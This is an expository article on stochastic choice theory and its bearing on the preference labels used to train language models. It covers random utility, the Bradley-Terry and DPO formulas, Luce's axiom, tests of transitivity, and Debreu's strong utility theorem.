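# Stochastic choice theory and noisy preference labels: random utility, utility differences and the option to abstain

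## Preference labels and choice probabilities

Stochastic choice theory is the branch of economics and mathematical psychology that uses probabilities to describe decisions. It starts from the observation that people who face the same two options twice often choose differently the second time. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), a book-length introduction to the field, describes the share of such reversals as substantial, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. A theory in which each person has one fixed ranking and always chooses the higher-ranked option cannot explain these reversals. Psychologists therefore began in the 1920s to treat judgments between similar stimuli as chance events. Economists later used the same kind of model for decisions such as how to travel through a city, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) recount in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human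 Feedback*.

That tutorial belongs to a newer application, training the language models behind chatbots. Developers show a person a prompt (a user's request) with two responses and record which one the person prefers as a preference label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Whether evaluators can do this reliably is open to doubt.

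If six of ten labels on the same prompt are for response a and four are for response b, standard training uses that split to estimate how much better a is than b. Whether this is justified depends on why the labels differ.

### Two readings of a choice probability

The choice probability p(a,b) is the probability that the chooser takes a when a and b are on offer. If six of ten labels favor a, the estimate of p(a,b) is 0.6. This number is ambiguous until we specify what varies from one label to the next.

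*Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes two interpretations of choice probabilities. In the first, the observer sees only how choices are distributed across a population. For example, the observer may know how many customers bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another, but cannot track individual customers between shops. Each customer may have stable tastes, in which case all the variation is between people. In the second, the observer watches one person who chooses randomly, for long enough to infer that person's choice probabilities.

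Six votes for a and four for b can come from ten annotators with firm preferences who answer once each, or from one annotator who wavers and answers ten times. Asking again would separate the two cases. The firm annotators would all repeat their answers, whereas a person who picks a with probability 0.6, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 for a fair coin.

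*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries. The same system wrote both responses, one with access to stored personal information about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when their first judgment had been "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better".

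If every comparison had the same choice probability and the two sessions were independent, 68% agreement would correspond to a probability of 0.8 for the favoured response, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because only ten people took part and some of the 24 mismatches may be switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that each annotator is consistent and that annotators only differ from one another.

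Developers can seldom tell from training data how much of the variation in preference labels comes from individuals wavering and how much from people disagreeing with each other. They usually fit the reward model to pairwise preferences pooled from many crowdworkers, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. A choice probability estimated from such a pool combines both sources in unknown proportions.

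### Forced choice and abstention

The ten labels also came from a question that allowed only two answers. In a forced choice the annotator must pick one of the options, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. An abstention is an answer that picks neither, for any reason, and its probability is 1 - p(a,b) - p(b,a). The standard formula for preference labels, the Bradley-Terry model, sets this probability to zero. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that responses to a prompt can differ so much that a human evaluator cannot compare some pairs.

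Suppose the developer had asked twelve people, and two of them had declined to choose. The estimates would then be 0.50 for p(a,b), 0.33 for p(b,a) and 0.17 for abstention. A developer who discards the two abstentions returns to a count of six to four. If the form had required those two people to choose, the count could have been eight to four, seven to five or six to six. Discarding abstentions therefore amounts to guessing that the abstainers would have voted in the same ratio as everyone else.

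The memory study discarded most of its judgments in this way. After quality checks it retained 821, of which 148 were "about the same". Because the "slightly better" answers had proved so unstable, the researchers used only the 291 "much better" pairs to build and evaluate their reward model. This is a defensible way to obtain a cleaner signal, but the resulting accuracy of 72.8% applies only to comparisons where people had a strong preference.

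### From votes to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assigns each response a number r, here called its reward, and sets

p(a,b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) - r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, and z = r(a) - r(b) is the utility gap. A gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Economists call this formula the binary logit model and can derive it by adding random noise from a particular distribution to each reward.

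The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all predicted labels unchanged, so one cannot tell from the labels whether a and b are both excellent or both poor. Zeng and colleagues note that the rewards become unique only after fixing the reward of one reference response. Rawat adds a practical restriction, that comparisons identify reward differences only over the range of responses they cover.

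To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss. When an annotator prefers response w to response l, the label contributes

-ln σ(r(w) - r(l)),

which is small if the reward model already gave w a much higher score and large if it had the order wrong. The average over all labels is the negative log-likelihood of the data. For the ten labels on a and b it is

L(z) = -0.6 ln σ(z) - 0.4 ln σ(-z).

The derivative of L is σ(z) - 0.6. Setting it to zero gives σ(z) = 0.6, so z = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, about 0.41.

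During fitting, each label moves the gap toward its own answer, with a weight equal to the probability that the current model gives to the opposite answer. At a gap of zero, every label has weight 0.5, so the six labels for a outweigh the four for b and the gap grows. At a gap of 0.41, the labels for a weigh 0.4 each and the labels for b weigh 0.6 each. Both sides then total 2.4, so the gap stops changing.

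This loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. With enough labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, the predicted choice probability will therefore approach the true probability.

Ten labels, six of them for a, are too few to show which response people prefer. The curvature of the total log-likelihood at its peak is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and the standard error of the utility gap is one over the square root of that, about 0.65. An approximate 95% interval around the estimate of 0.41 runs from -0.86 to 1.67, which corresponds to a probability of choosing a between 0.30 and 0.84. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce a split of six to four, or a more uneven one, about three times in four. If the share for a stayed at 60%, the interval would exclude zero after roughly a hundred labels.

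The utility gap is even harder to estimate from a single label, which is all the memory study had for most of its pairs, since each participant judged responses to their own queries. The likelihood of one label keeps rising as the gap widens, so no finite gap maximizes it. Reward models avoid this problem because they score all responses with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs also inform the estimate for each pair. This reduces sampling error but assumes that the pairs have something in common that the model can detect.

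### The same step without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same formula, but trains the language model on the labels without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

The derivation starts from the second half of RLHF. Write π(y) for the probability that the language model gives response y to the prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. Researchers call such a distribution over responses a policy. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This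 problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The term with Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the utility gap:

r(a) - r(b) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) - β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)).

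Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward gap in the reward-model loss with the right-hand side. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, and a developer can minimise it on a fixed set of labels. The cancellation works because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference of two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions, because for any reward function, some policy represents it up to a shift that is constant within each prompt. Such a shift affects neither the predicted labels nor the best policy.

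The size of the gap directly affects what the language model writes. If a and b have a gap of ln 1.5, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a against b by 1.5 to the power 1/β, so the odds rise by half when β = 1 and about 58-fold when β = 0.1. This holds for both RLHF and DPO, since they aim at the same optimum. A modest majority among annotators can therefore become near-certainty in the output, and an error in the estimated gap is amplified in the same way.

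### What would make the reading correct

Minimizing the loss on ten labels that split six to four gives a utility difference of 0.41, regardless of what produced the split. The labels could come from a single annotator who finds response A slightly better and sometimes errs, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from ten bored annotators who clicked at random. We therefore need to know which facts about people would justify interpreting the split as a difference of that size in how good they find the two responses.

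Using the formula means assuming that each response has a single number, its reward, and that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, through the logistic function. Choice data can contradict these assumptions. If people choose a over b with probability 0.6 and b over some third response c with probability 0.6, the two reward differences add up to 0.81, so under the formula people must choose a over c with probability 0.69. If they choose a over c with any other probability, no assignment of rewards fits all three pairs.

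Lambert and colleagues raise a problem that arises before the choice of formula. The idea of reward as a stable function, which returns the same value in the same situation, came to reinforcement learning from control engineering, but human preferences change with experience. They therefore treat reward models as targets for optimisation, without calling them accurate representations of human values. Rawat reaches a similar view from economics, where a fitted utility counts as evidence about welfare only if it has a structural interpretation, meaning an account of how preferences produced the choices.

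Stochastic choice theory offers three main explanations for why choices vary. In random utility models, people always choose the option they like best at that moment, but their tastes change between occasions or differ between people. Strong utility models keep the utilities fixed and attribute the variation to noisy perception of the gap between them, so people misjudge small gaps more often than large ones. In models of deliberate randomisation, people with fixed preferences vary their choices on purpose because they prefer a mixture of the two options to either one alone.

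## Random utility as a distribution over rankings

Random utility models attribute variation in choices to variation in utilities. They don't specify why utilities vary, so the same mathematics covers both one annotator whose mood shifts and a pool of annotators with different tastes.

### Two definitions of the same model

One way to define the model is to give each option x a random number U(x), its utility. Chance fixes all these numbers together on each occasion, and the person takes the option with the largest one. For a pair,

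p(a,b) = Pr(U(a) > U(b)).

The definition requires that two options have equal utility with probability zero. This suits a forced choice, where the person cannot report a tie.

The other definition uses rankings instead of utilities. A ranking lists the options from best to worst, so abc means a is best and c is worst. A ranking r is drawn with probability v(r), and the person chooses the available option ranked highest in r. The choice probability p(a,b) is the total probability of all rankings that place a above b.

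On a finite set of options, the two definitions allow exactly the same choice probabilities, a result that goes back to Henry Block and Jacob Marschak around 1960. To get from utilities to rankings, we sort the options by utility on each draw and let v(r) be the probability that the result is the ranking r. On any menu (the set of options on offer), the option with the highest utility is also the highest in r, so every choice stays the same. To get from rankings to utilities, we draw a ranking r with probability v(r) and let U(x) be the number of options below x. For example, the ranking abc gives U(a) = 2, U(b) = 1 and U(c) = 0. The person again chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu.

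The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are arbitrary. Replacing them with 100, 1 and 0 changes no choice, and the numbers could even differ from draw to draw. So in the general model, a choice probability of 0.6 means only that rankings with a above b have a total probability of 0.6. It gives no information about how much better a is. Reward-model training gets a utility gap of 0.41 from a six-to-four vote by adding an assumption about the shape of the noise.

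### Thurstone's normal noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone made the first such assumption in 1927. Böckenholt (2006) recounts in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* that Thurstone represented each option by a random variable on a utility continuum, an idea he took from research on the perception of physical stimuli. He knew he could not tell whether choice is inherently random or depends on many unmeasured causes, but his model works in either case. Marschak introduced the approach to economics in 1960 and coined the term random utility maximisation.

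Split each utility into a fixed part and a random part, U(x) = m(x) + e(x), and let the random parts follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The person chooses a over b if e(b) - e(a) is smaller than m(a) - m(b). A difference of two jointly normal variables is itself normal, with variance

s² = var(e(a)) + var(e(b)) - 2 cov(e(a), e(b)).

Therefore

p(a,b) = Φ((m(a) - m(b)) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Economists call this the probit model.

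The covariance can greatly change the choice probability. Suppose that m(a) exceeds m(b) by 1 and that both random parts have variance 1. If they are independent, s² is 2 and the person chooses a with probability 0.76. If their correlation is 0.9, s² falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 0.99. Such correlation is plausible for two similar responses, because whatever makes an annotator like one of them on a given day also raises the utility of the other. The same difference in average utility can therefore produce a more lopsided vote when the responses are similar than when they are dissimilar.

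Pairwise data determine only the ratio of the gap to s, so comparing gaps across pairs requires a further restriction on Thurstone's model. The usual restriction is that s is the same for every pair.

### Gumbel noise and the logistic formula

The Bradley-Terry model follows from random utility if the random parts are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(-exp(-t)). Statisticians use this distribution to model the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a year. Its upper tail is longer than its lower tail.

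Take a menu D that contains a, and suppose that e(a) has the value t. Another option b falls short of a if e(b) is less than t + m(a) - m(b), which has probability

exp(-exp(-t) exp(m(b) - m(a))).

Because the random parts are independent, the probability that every other option has lower utility than a is the product of these terms. Multiplying this product by the density of e(a), exp(-t) exp(-exp(-t)), and collecting the exponents gives exp(-t) exp(-S exp(-t)), where S is the sum of exp(m(x) - m(a)) over all x in D, including a.

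It remains to integrate over t. Substituting q = exp(-t) turns the integral into that of exp(-Sq) for q from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Hence the probability of choosing a from D is

p(a; D) = exp(m(a)) / Σ exp(m(x)), with the sum over all x in D.

For a menu of two options, this is σ(m(a) - m(b)), the formula that reward models and DPO use, with m as the reward.

Böckenholt cites a result by Eric Holman and Anthony Marley that Gumbel noise is the only noise compatible with this formula when menus have three or more options. For pairs, only the difference between the two random parts matters, and other distributions can produce the same difference. Two independent draws from a suitable symmetric distribution, for example, can also have a logistic difference, even though the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. So even if pairwise labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, they would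 not determine the distribution of the noise behind each response.

### Luce's choice axiom and near-duplicate options

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing a rather than b be the same on every menu that contains both. If people choose a twice as often as b when only those two are available, they must still choose a twice as often as b when c and d are added. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives.

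The formula follows in two steps when no choice probability is zero. Pick a reference option, give it weight 1, and give every other option x a weight w(x) equal to its odds against the reference. The axiom fixes the odds between any two options at the ratio of their weights on every menu, and since the probabilities on a menu add up to one,

p(x; D) = w(x) / Σ w(y), with the sum over all y in D.

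Writing w(x) as exp(m(x)) gives the Gumbel result again.

The axiom fails when a menu contains near-duplicates. Suppose annotators split evenly between a short answer a and a long answer b, and a developer adds a′, a copy of a with one comma moved. Under the axiom, all three answers have equal weights, so b's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But annotators who preferred the long answer have no reason to switch when a second copy of the short one is added. More plausibly, b keeps its half, and a and a′ get a quarter each. A distribution over rankings can produce this pattern by giving probability 1/4 to each of aa′b, a′ab, baa′ and ba′a.

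In that example every pair splits evenly, so the pairwise labels fit the Bradley-Terry model and only the three-way choice departs from it. Adding a slightly improved option makes the pairwise labels depart from it too. Let a⁺ be the short answer a with a spelling mistake corrected. Half the annotators rank a⁺ first, a second and b third, and the other half rank b first, a⁺ second and a third. Everyone then prefers a⁺ to a, while each of the short answers splits evenly against b. In the Bradley-Terry model, the even splits force all three rewards to be equal, but the unanimous preference requires an infinite gap in reward between a⁺ and a. If 99% of annotators prefer a⁺ to a, and a splits evenly with b, the model predicts that 99% will also prefer a⁺ to b.

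Every annotator in this example has a stable and consistent ranking. The model fails because it assumes independent noise, but annotators' opinions of the two short answers are correlated.

### Conditions on choices from larger menus

Any assumption about the noise can be wrong, so theorists have asked which choice probabilities are compatible with random utility under no such assumption. The complete answer requires data from every menu. With three options the conditions include

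- p(a; abc) ≥ 0,
- p(a; ab) - p(a; abc) ≥ 0,
- 1 - p(a; ab) - p(a; ac) + p(a; abc) ≥ 0,

and their counterparts for the other options. Here p(a; abc) is the probability of choosing a from all three options, and p(a; ab) is just p(a,b).

Each left-hand side is the probability of a set of rankings. The line with two terms is the probability that a beats b but is not the best of the three, which happens only in the ranking cab. Requiring it to be nonnegative means that adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing a. The line with four terms is the probability that both b and c rank above a. If people choose a over b with probability 0.9 and over c with the same probability, this condition requires them to choose a from the full menu with probability at least 0.8.

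For any number of options, the Block-Marschak inequalities state that

Σ (-1)^k p(x; E) ≥ 0 for every menu D and every option x in D,

where the sum runs over all menus E that contain D, and k is the number of options in E but not in D. The sum is the probability that x is the best option in D while every option outside D stands above x. Probabilities cannot be negative, so every random utility model satisfies the inequalities. Block and Marschak established this much, and in 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) relates. If choice probabilities from all menus satisfy the inequalities, some distribution over rankings produces them.

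A later proof by Samuel Fiorini shows why the converse holds. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) describe its construction in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. The proof uses a network with one node for every set of options, from the empty set to the full set, and an arrow from each set to every set formed by adding one option. Each route from the empty set to the full set adds the options one at a time, which ranks them from worst to best. The arrow that adds x to complete D carries a flow equal to the Block-Marschak sum for x and D. Because the choice probabilities on each menu add up to one, the flow into every intermediate node equals the flow out. If no arrow's flow is negative, one can split the total flow of one unit into complete routes, and the share on each route is the probability of its ranking.

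Preference labels do not provide the data for this test, because annotators usually see two responses at a time and the condition for a pair involves every larger menu that contains it. The test has n × 2^(n-1) inequalities for n options, which is 12 for three options and more than ten million for twenty.

### Conditions on pairs alone

When only pairwise choices are available, the question becomes whether some distribution over rankings fits them, whatever it would imply for larger menus. One necessary condition is easy to derive. No ranking can place a above b, b above c and c above a, so each ranking satisfies at most two of these three statements. The average over rankings cannot exceed two either, and therefore

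p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. Running through the three options in the opposite order gives a lower bound of 1 on the same sum.

The triangle inequality is sometimes much looser than the Bradley-Terry model. When p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.6, the Bradley-Terry model requires p(a,c) to be about 0.69, whereas the inequality allows anything from 0.2 to 1. But the inequality also excludes some patterns that look orderly. If people choose a over b with probability 0.9, b over c with probability 0.9 and a over c with probability 0.7, the majorities all agree with the ranking abc. However, the sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no distribution over rankings can produce these choices.

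The choice probabilities that a distribution over rankings can produce form a geometric solid called the linear ordering polytope. Each ranking can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair of options to record which is ranked higher. Three options make three pairs, so the possible lists are the eight corners of a cube. Six corners correspond to rankings and the other two to cycles. A distribution over rankings gives a weighted average of their corners, and the polytope is the set of all such averages. For three options, it is the cube with a pyramid cut off at each cyclic corner. Each pyramid takes up a sixth of the cube's volume, so the polytope fills two thirds of it.

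For up to five options the triangle inequalities, together with the requirements of forced choice, describe the polytope completely. Beyond five they are still necessary but no longer sufficient. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) gives the number of inequalities in a full description, including the trivial bounds on each probability:

| Options | Inequalities |
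|---|---|
| 6 | 910 |
| 7 | 87,472 |
| 8 | at least 488 million |

A manageable list of conditions is unlikely to exist for larger numbers of options. Suppose that placing one option above another earns a certain number of points, set separately for each pair, and we want the ranking with the highest total. This is called the linear ordering problem, and it is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm fast on every instance would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have resisted one. The best ranking is always a corner of the polytope. Testing whether a given point lies inside the polytope is also NP-hard, because a fast test would lead to a fast way of finding that corner. Chang and colleagues give what they believe is the first detailed proof. Doignon and Saito, in *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*, contrast this with Falmagne's theorem, which gives an explicit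 list of conditions when choices from all menus are available.

NP-hardness describes how the worst case grows, and problems of moderate size can still be solved. Chang and colleagues' new solver took between 14 seconds and about two hours on simulated pairwise data for 35 options. A developer with four responses to a prompt doesn't need a solver, since four options have only eight triangle inequalities to check.

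### A majority cycle without inconsistent people

Suppose a third of annotators hold each of the rankings abc, bca and cab. The first and last rankings place a above b, so p(a,b) = 2/3. Similarly, p(b,c) = 2/3 and p(c,a) = 2/3. A majority therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, although every annotator's ranking is consistent. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The three probabilities sum to 2, the maximum under random utility, so the majorities in a cycle of three cannot all exceed 2/3.

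The same thing can happen within one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two proposed places is closer. On each of three days she teaches near a different one of three meeting places, so she ranks the places differently each day. Over the term, the student records a cycle in her choices, with majorities of two thirds. He concludes that she is irrational, although she followed the same rule every time.

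Random utility therefore permits violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majorities must not form a cycle. Thurstone's normal model rules them out, because a wins a majority against b exactly when m(a) is larger than m(b), and this ordering cannot contain a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model rules them out for the same reason. If a developer fits it to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs above, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would for annotators who choose at random.

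### Different populations with identical labels

Pairwise labels can also fail to distinguish very different distributions over rankings. Suppose half of the annotators hold the ranking abc and the other half hold its reverse, cba. The annotators split evenly on every pair of options, so all pairwise choice probabilities are 1/2. The probabilities are the same if all six possible rankings are equally common, because for each pair, three rankings place one option higher and three place the other higher.

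The first population consists of two opposed camps that both rank b in the middle, while the rankings in the second have no pattern. Additional pairwise labels, pooled without annotator identities, cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. Asking annotators a single question, which of the three responses is best, would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population would pick b, while a third of the second would.

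The information missing from pairwise choices grows quickly with the number of options. Five options have ten pairs and so ten choice probabilities, but a distribution over their 120 rankings has 119 free parameters.

With four or more options, choice probabilities from every possible menu may not determine the distribution over rankings. For example, an equal mixture of the rankings abcd and badc gives the same choice probabilities as an equal mixture of abdc and bacd, because in both, a and b always rank above c and d, and each of these two pairs splits evenly. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first mixture, and prefer d to c in the second. To tell the mixtures apart, a developer has to know which labels came from the same annotator. This information matters for any attempt to group annotators by taste.

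### Tests with forced choices between gambles

Random utility is restrictive enough to test. With five options, the linear ordering polytope fills only about 5% of the space of possible choice probabilities, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*.

Regenwetter and colleagues began with an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that some people have intransitive preferences. Tversky used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Each participant chose between the two gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with unrelated choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it in most of the repetitions. By this definition, the academic in the example above would also have intransitive preferences.

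The choice frequencies of six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the polytope. But frequencies from 20 repetitions vary by chance, and a person whose true probabilities lie on the edge of the polytope will often produce frequencies outside it. The standard chi-square test does not allow for this, so Regenwetter and colleagues used a test whose distribution depends on the shape of the polytope near the best-fitting point. With that test, only one participant violated random utility significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Tversky had also picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices.

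Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They added two more sets of five gambles, one with equal expected winnings of $8.80 and one with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Each student chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs in each set and later played one randomly selected choice for real. This produced 54 data sets, one for each student and set of gambles. Two of them violated the triangle inequalities significantly at the 5% level, and we would expect up to about three to do so by chance alone.

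The overall rate of violations is consistent with chance. But both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If the two had fallen at random among the 54 sets, they would have come from the same student only about 4% of the time. Random utility may well describe only 17 of the 18 students.

To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers drew 1,000 points at random from outside the polytope and simulated an experiment for each. The test rejected random utility in 76.6% of the simulations. That rate is an average over all possible violations, many of them large, so the test is less likely to detect a slight one.

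A good fit is also weaker evidence of stable or even meaningful preferences than it may appear. Bored annotators who click at random would pass the test, because their choice probabilities are all 1/2, which puts them at the centre of the polytope. Random choices make a quarter of triples cyclic on average, so 20 rounds with ten triples each would contain about 50 cyclic triples. One student produced 55 in the set with equal expected winnings and still passed comfortably (p = 0.48).

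The test also does not rule out intransitive preferences. A person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a half of the time, and the reverse the other half, also chooses each option in each pair with probability 1/2. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but defend their own model as simpler.

They object mainly to forced choice. A form that accepts only a or b forces every answer to be a strict preference, so a failed test could mean that people are intransitive or just that they are sometimes indifferent. They recommend letting participants report indifference, which leads to distributions over weak orders or partial orders instead of rankings.

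### Tests with larger menus

For *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020), McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues collected the choices that Falmagne's theorem requires. They had 141 people choose six times from each of the 26 menus of two or more options that can be formed from five lotteries. For each participant, they compared random utility with a model that puts no restrictions on choice probabilities. The evidence strongly favoured random utility for a large majority of participants and went strongly against it for four. Given these and the pairwise results, random utility describes well how most individuals choose between simple gambles. These results may not extend to judgments of long texts, because readers may attend to different features of the same response depending on which other responses they see with it.

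Chang and colleagues applied the same kind of test to two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose from menus of Apple Watches drawn from a range of 18. The 8,807 menus included every pair, every triple and a 3% sample of the larger menus, and the researchers submitted each menu 2,000 times with the items in random order. They rejected random utility for both models, with p-values that rounded to 0.000. With more than 17 million choices per model, a test can detect even minor departures, so the small p-values don't show that the departures are large. The researchers also measured how far each model's choices were from the nearest random utility model. The distance was smaller for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the difference was significant at the 10% level. If a developer replaces human labels with labels from such models, no distribution over rankings will reproduce their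 choices exactly, so neither will the Bradley-Terry model, a special case of random utility.

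## Utility differences and the strength of preference

In the general random utility model, a choice probability of 0.6 gives no information about how much better a is than b. Strong utility models supply that information by assuming that people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage is. Each option has one fixed utility, and

p(a,b) = F(u(a) - u(b)),

where the link function F is strictly increasing. In a forced choice F(-z) must equal 1 - F(z), so equally good options split evenly. Only the answers vary from one occasion to the next, not the utilities.

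Psychologists used this idea to measure sensations before economists applied it to preferences. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from how often people could tell two stimuli apart, which is why the idea is also called "Fechnerian". *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) cites an adage from that tradition: differences that people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never.

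The formula fails when people always make the same choice. Most people would always take six cents over five cents, and $5,000 over nothing. Both choice probabilities are 1, so the formula would make the two utility gaps equal. Davidson and Marschak avoid this absurd result by assuming that all choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The theory therefore does not cover a pair of responses for which annotators always prefer the same one, and their unanimity does not show how large the utility gap is.

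### Debreu's theorem

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular link function from the start. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu instead asked which choice probabilities guarantee that some u and some F exist. His answer has two conditions. The quadruple condition is that, for all options a, b, c and d,

p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).

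Every strong utility model satisfies the quadruple condition, because u(a) - u(b) ≥ u(c) - u(d) rearranges to u(a) - u(c) ≥ u(b) - u(d). For example, if people choose a over b with probability 0.7 and c over d with probability 0.6, the condition implies that they choose a over c at least as often as b over d.

The other condition, solvability, requires that if p(a,b) ≥ q ≥ p(a,c) for some q between 0 and 1, there is an option e with p(a,e) = q. Ryan (2015) states in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* that the two conditions together guarantee a utility u for which p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when u(a) - u(b) ≥ u(c) - u(d). The link function F then maps each utility difference to a choice probability.

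To see how the conditions produce a utility scale, start with the ranking. If c and d are the same option, p(c,d) is 1/2, and the quadruple condition becomes

p(a,b) ≥ 1/2 exactly when p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c).

Therefore, if an option is chosen over b at least half the time, it is chosen over any third option at least as often as b is. This ranks all the options without cycles.

The quadruple condition also makes the gaps between options add up consistently. Suppose p(a,b) = p(a′,b′) and p(b,c) = p(b′,c′). Then the condition gives p(a,a′) = p(b,b′) and p(b,b′) = p(c,c′). Hence p(a,a′) = p(c,c′), and by the condition again, p(a,c) = p(a′,c′). The choice probabilities for the steps from a to b and from b to c therefore determine the probability for a against c. For example, if p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.6 and p(a,c) = 0.69, then any other three options with p(a′,b′) = p(b′,c′) = 0.6 also have p(a′,c′) = 0.69.

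Solvability lets us build a utility scale from equal steps. If people choose option x₁ over option x₀ with probability 0.6, we can define the gap between them as one unit. As long as better options remain, solvability guarantees an x₂ with p(x₂,x₁) = 0.6, then an x₃, and so on, and we assign x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Solvability also guarantees a midpoint m with p(x₁,m) = p(m,x₀), which has utility 0.5. Repeated halving determines the utility of every other option to any desired precision. All pairs that are two units apart have the same choice probability, F(2).

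*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), an essay from around 1960 that is now online, uses a geometric result about three families of parallel lines. The horizontal axis represents the first option of a pair and the vertical axis the second, and each curve connects all pairs with the same choice probability. A utility exists if stretching both axes in the same way can turn these curves into parallel straight lines. The three families are then the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the straightened curves.

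The utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation, αu + β with α > 0, because only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can therefore say that one utility difference is twice as large as another, but not that one option is twice as good as another. The Bradley-Terry model fixes F and therefore the unit, so only the zero point remains arbitrary.

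The theorem leaves the shape of F to the data. If two steps each have a choice probability of 0.6, a logistic link predicts 0.692 for the combined gap and a normal link 0.694, too close to tell apart in practice. With two steps of 0.9 the predictions are 0.988 and 0.995, so the expected share of votes for the worse option is more than twice as large under the logistic link. The logistic link also has an exact test, due to Luce. When no choice probability is zero, it holds if and only if

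p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(a,c) p(c,b) p(b,a)

for every three options. In words, people who judge each pair independently are as likely to produce a cycle in one direction as in the other.

### Finite sets of responses

Four responses to a prompt cannot satisfy Debreu's solvability unless every pair splits evenly. If people choose a over b with probability 0.6, solvability requires a separate option for each of the infinitely many probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. Even the set of all possible texts is too small, because one can number the texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no such list can cover all the real numbers between 0.5 and 0.6.

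Ryan points out that the set of all lotteries over some fixed outcomes is a familiar setting rich enough for solvability. As the odds in a lottery between b and c shift gradually from b to c, the probability of choosing a over that lottery can change gradually too. But annotators compare texts, and they are rarely asked to judge a lottery such as a 30% chance of one text and a 70% chance of another.

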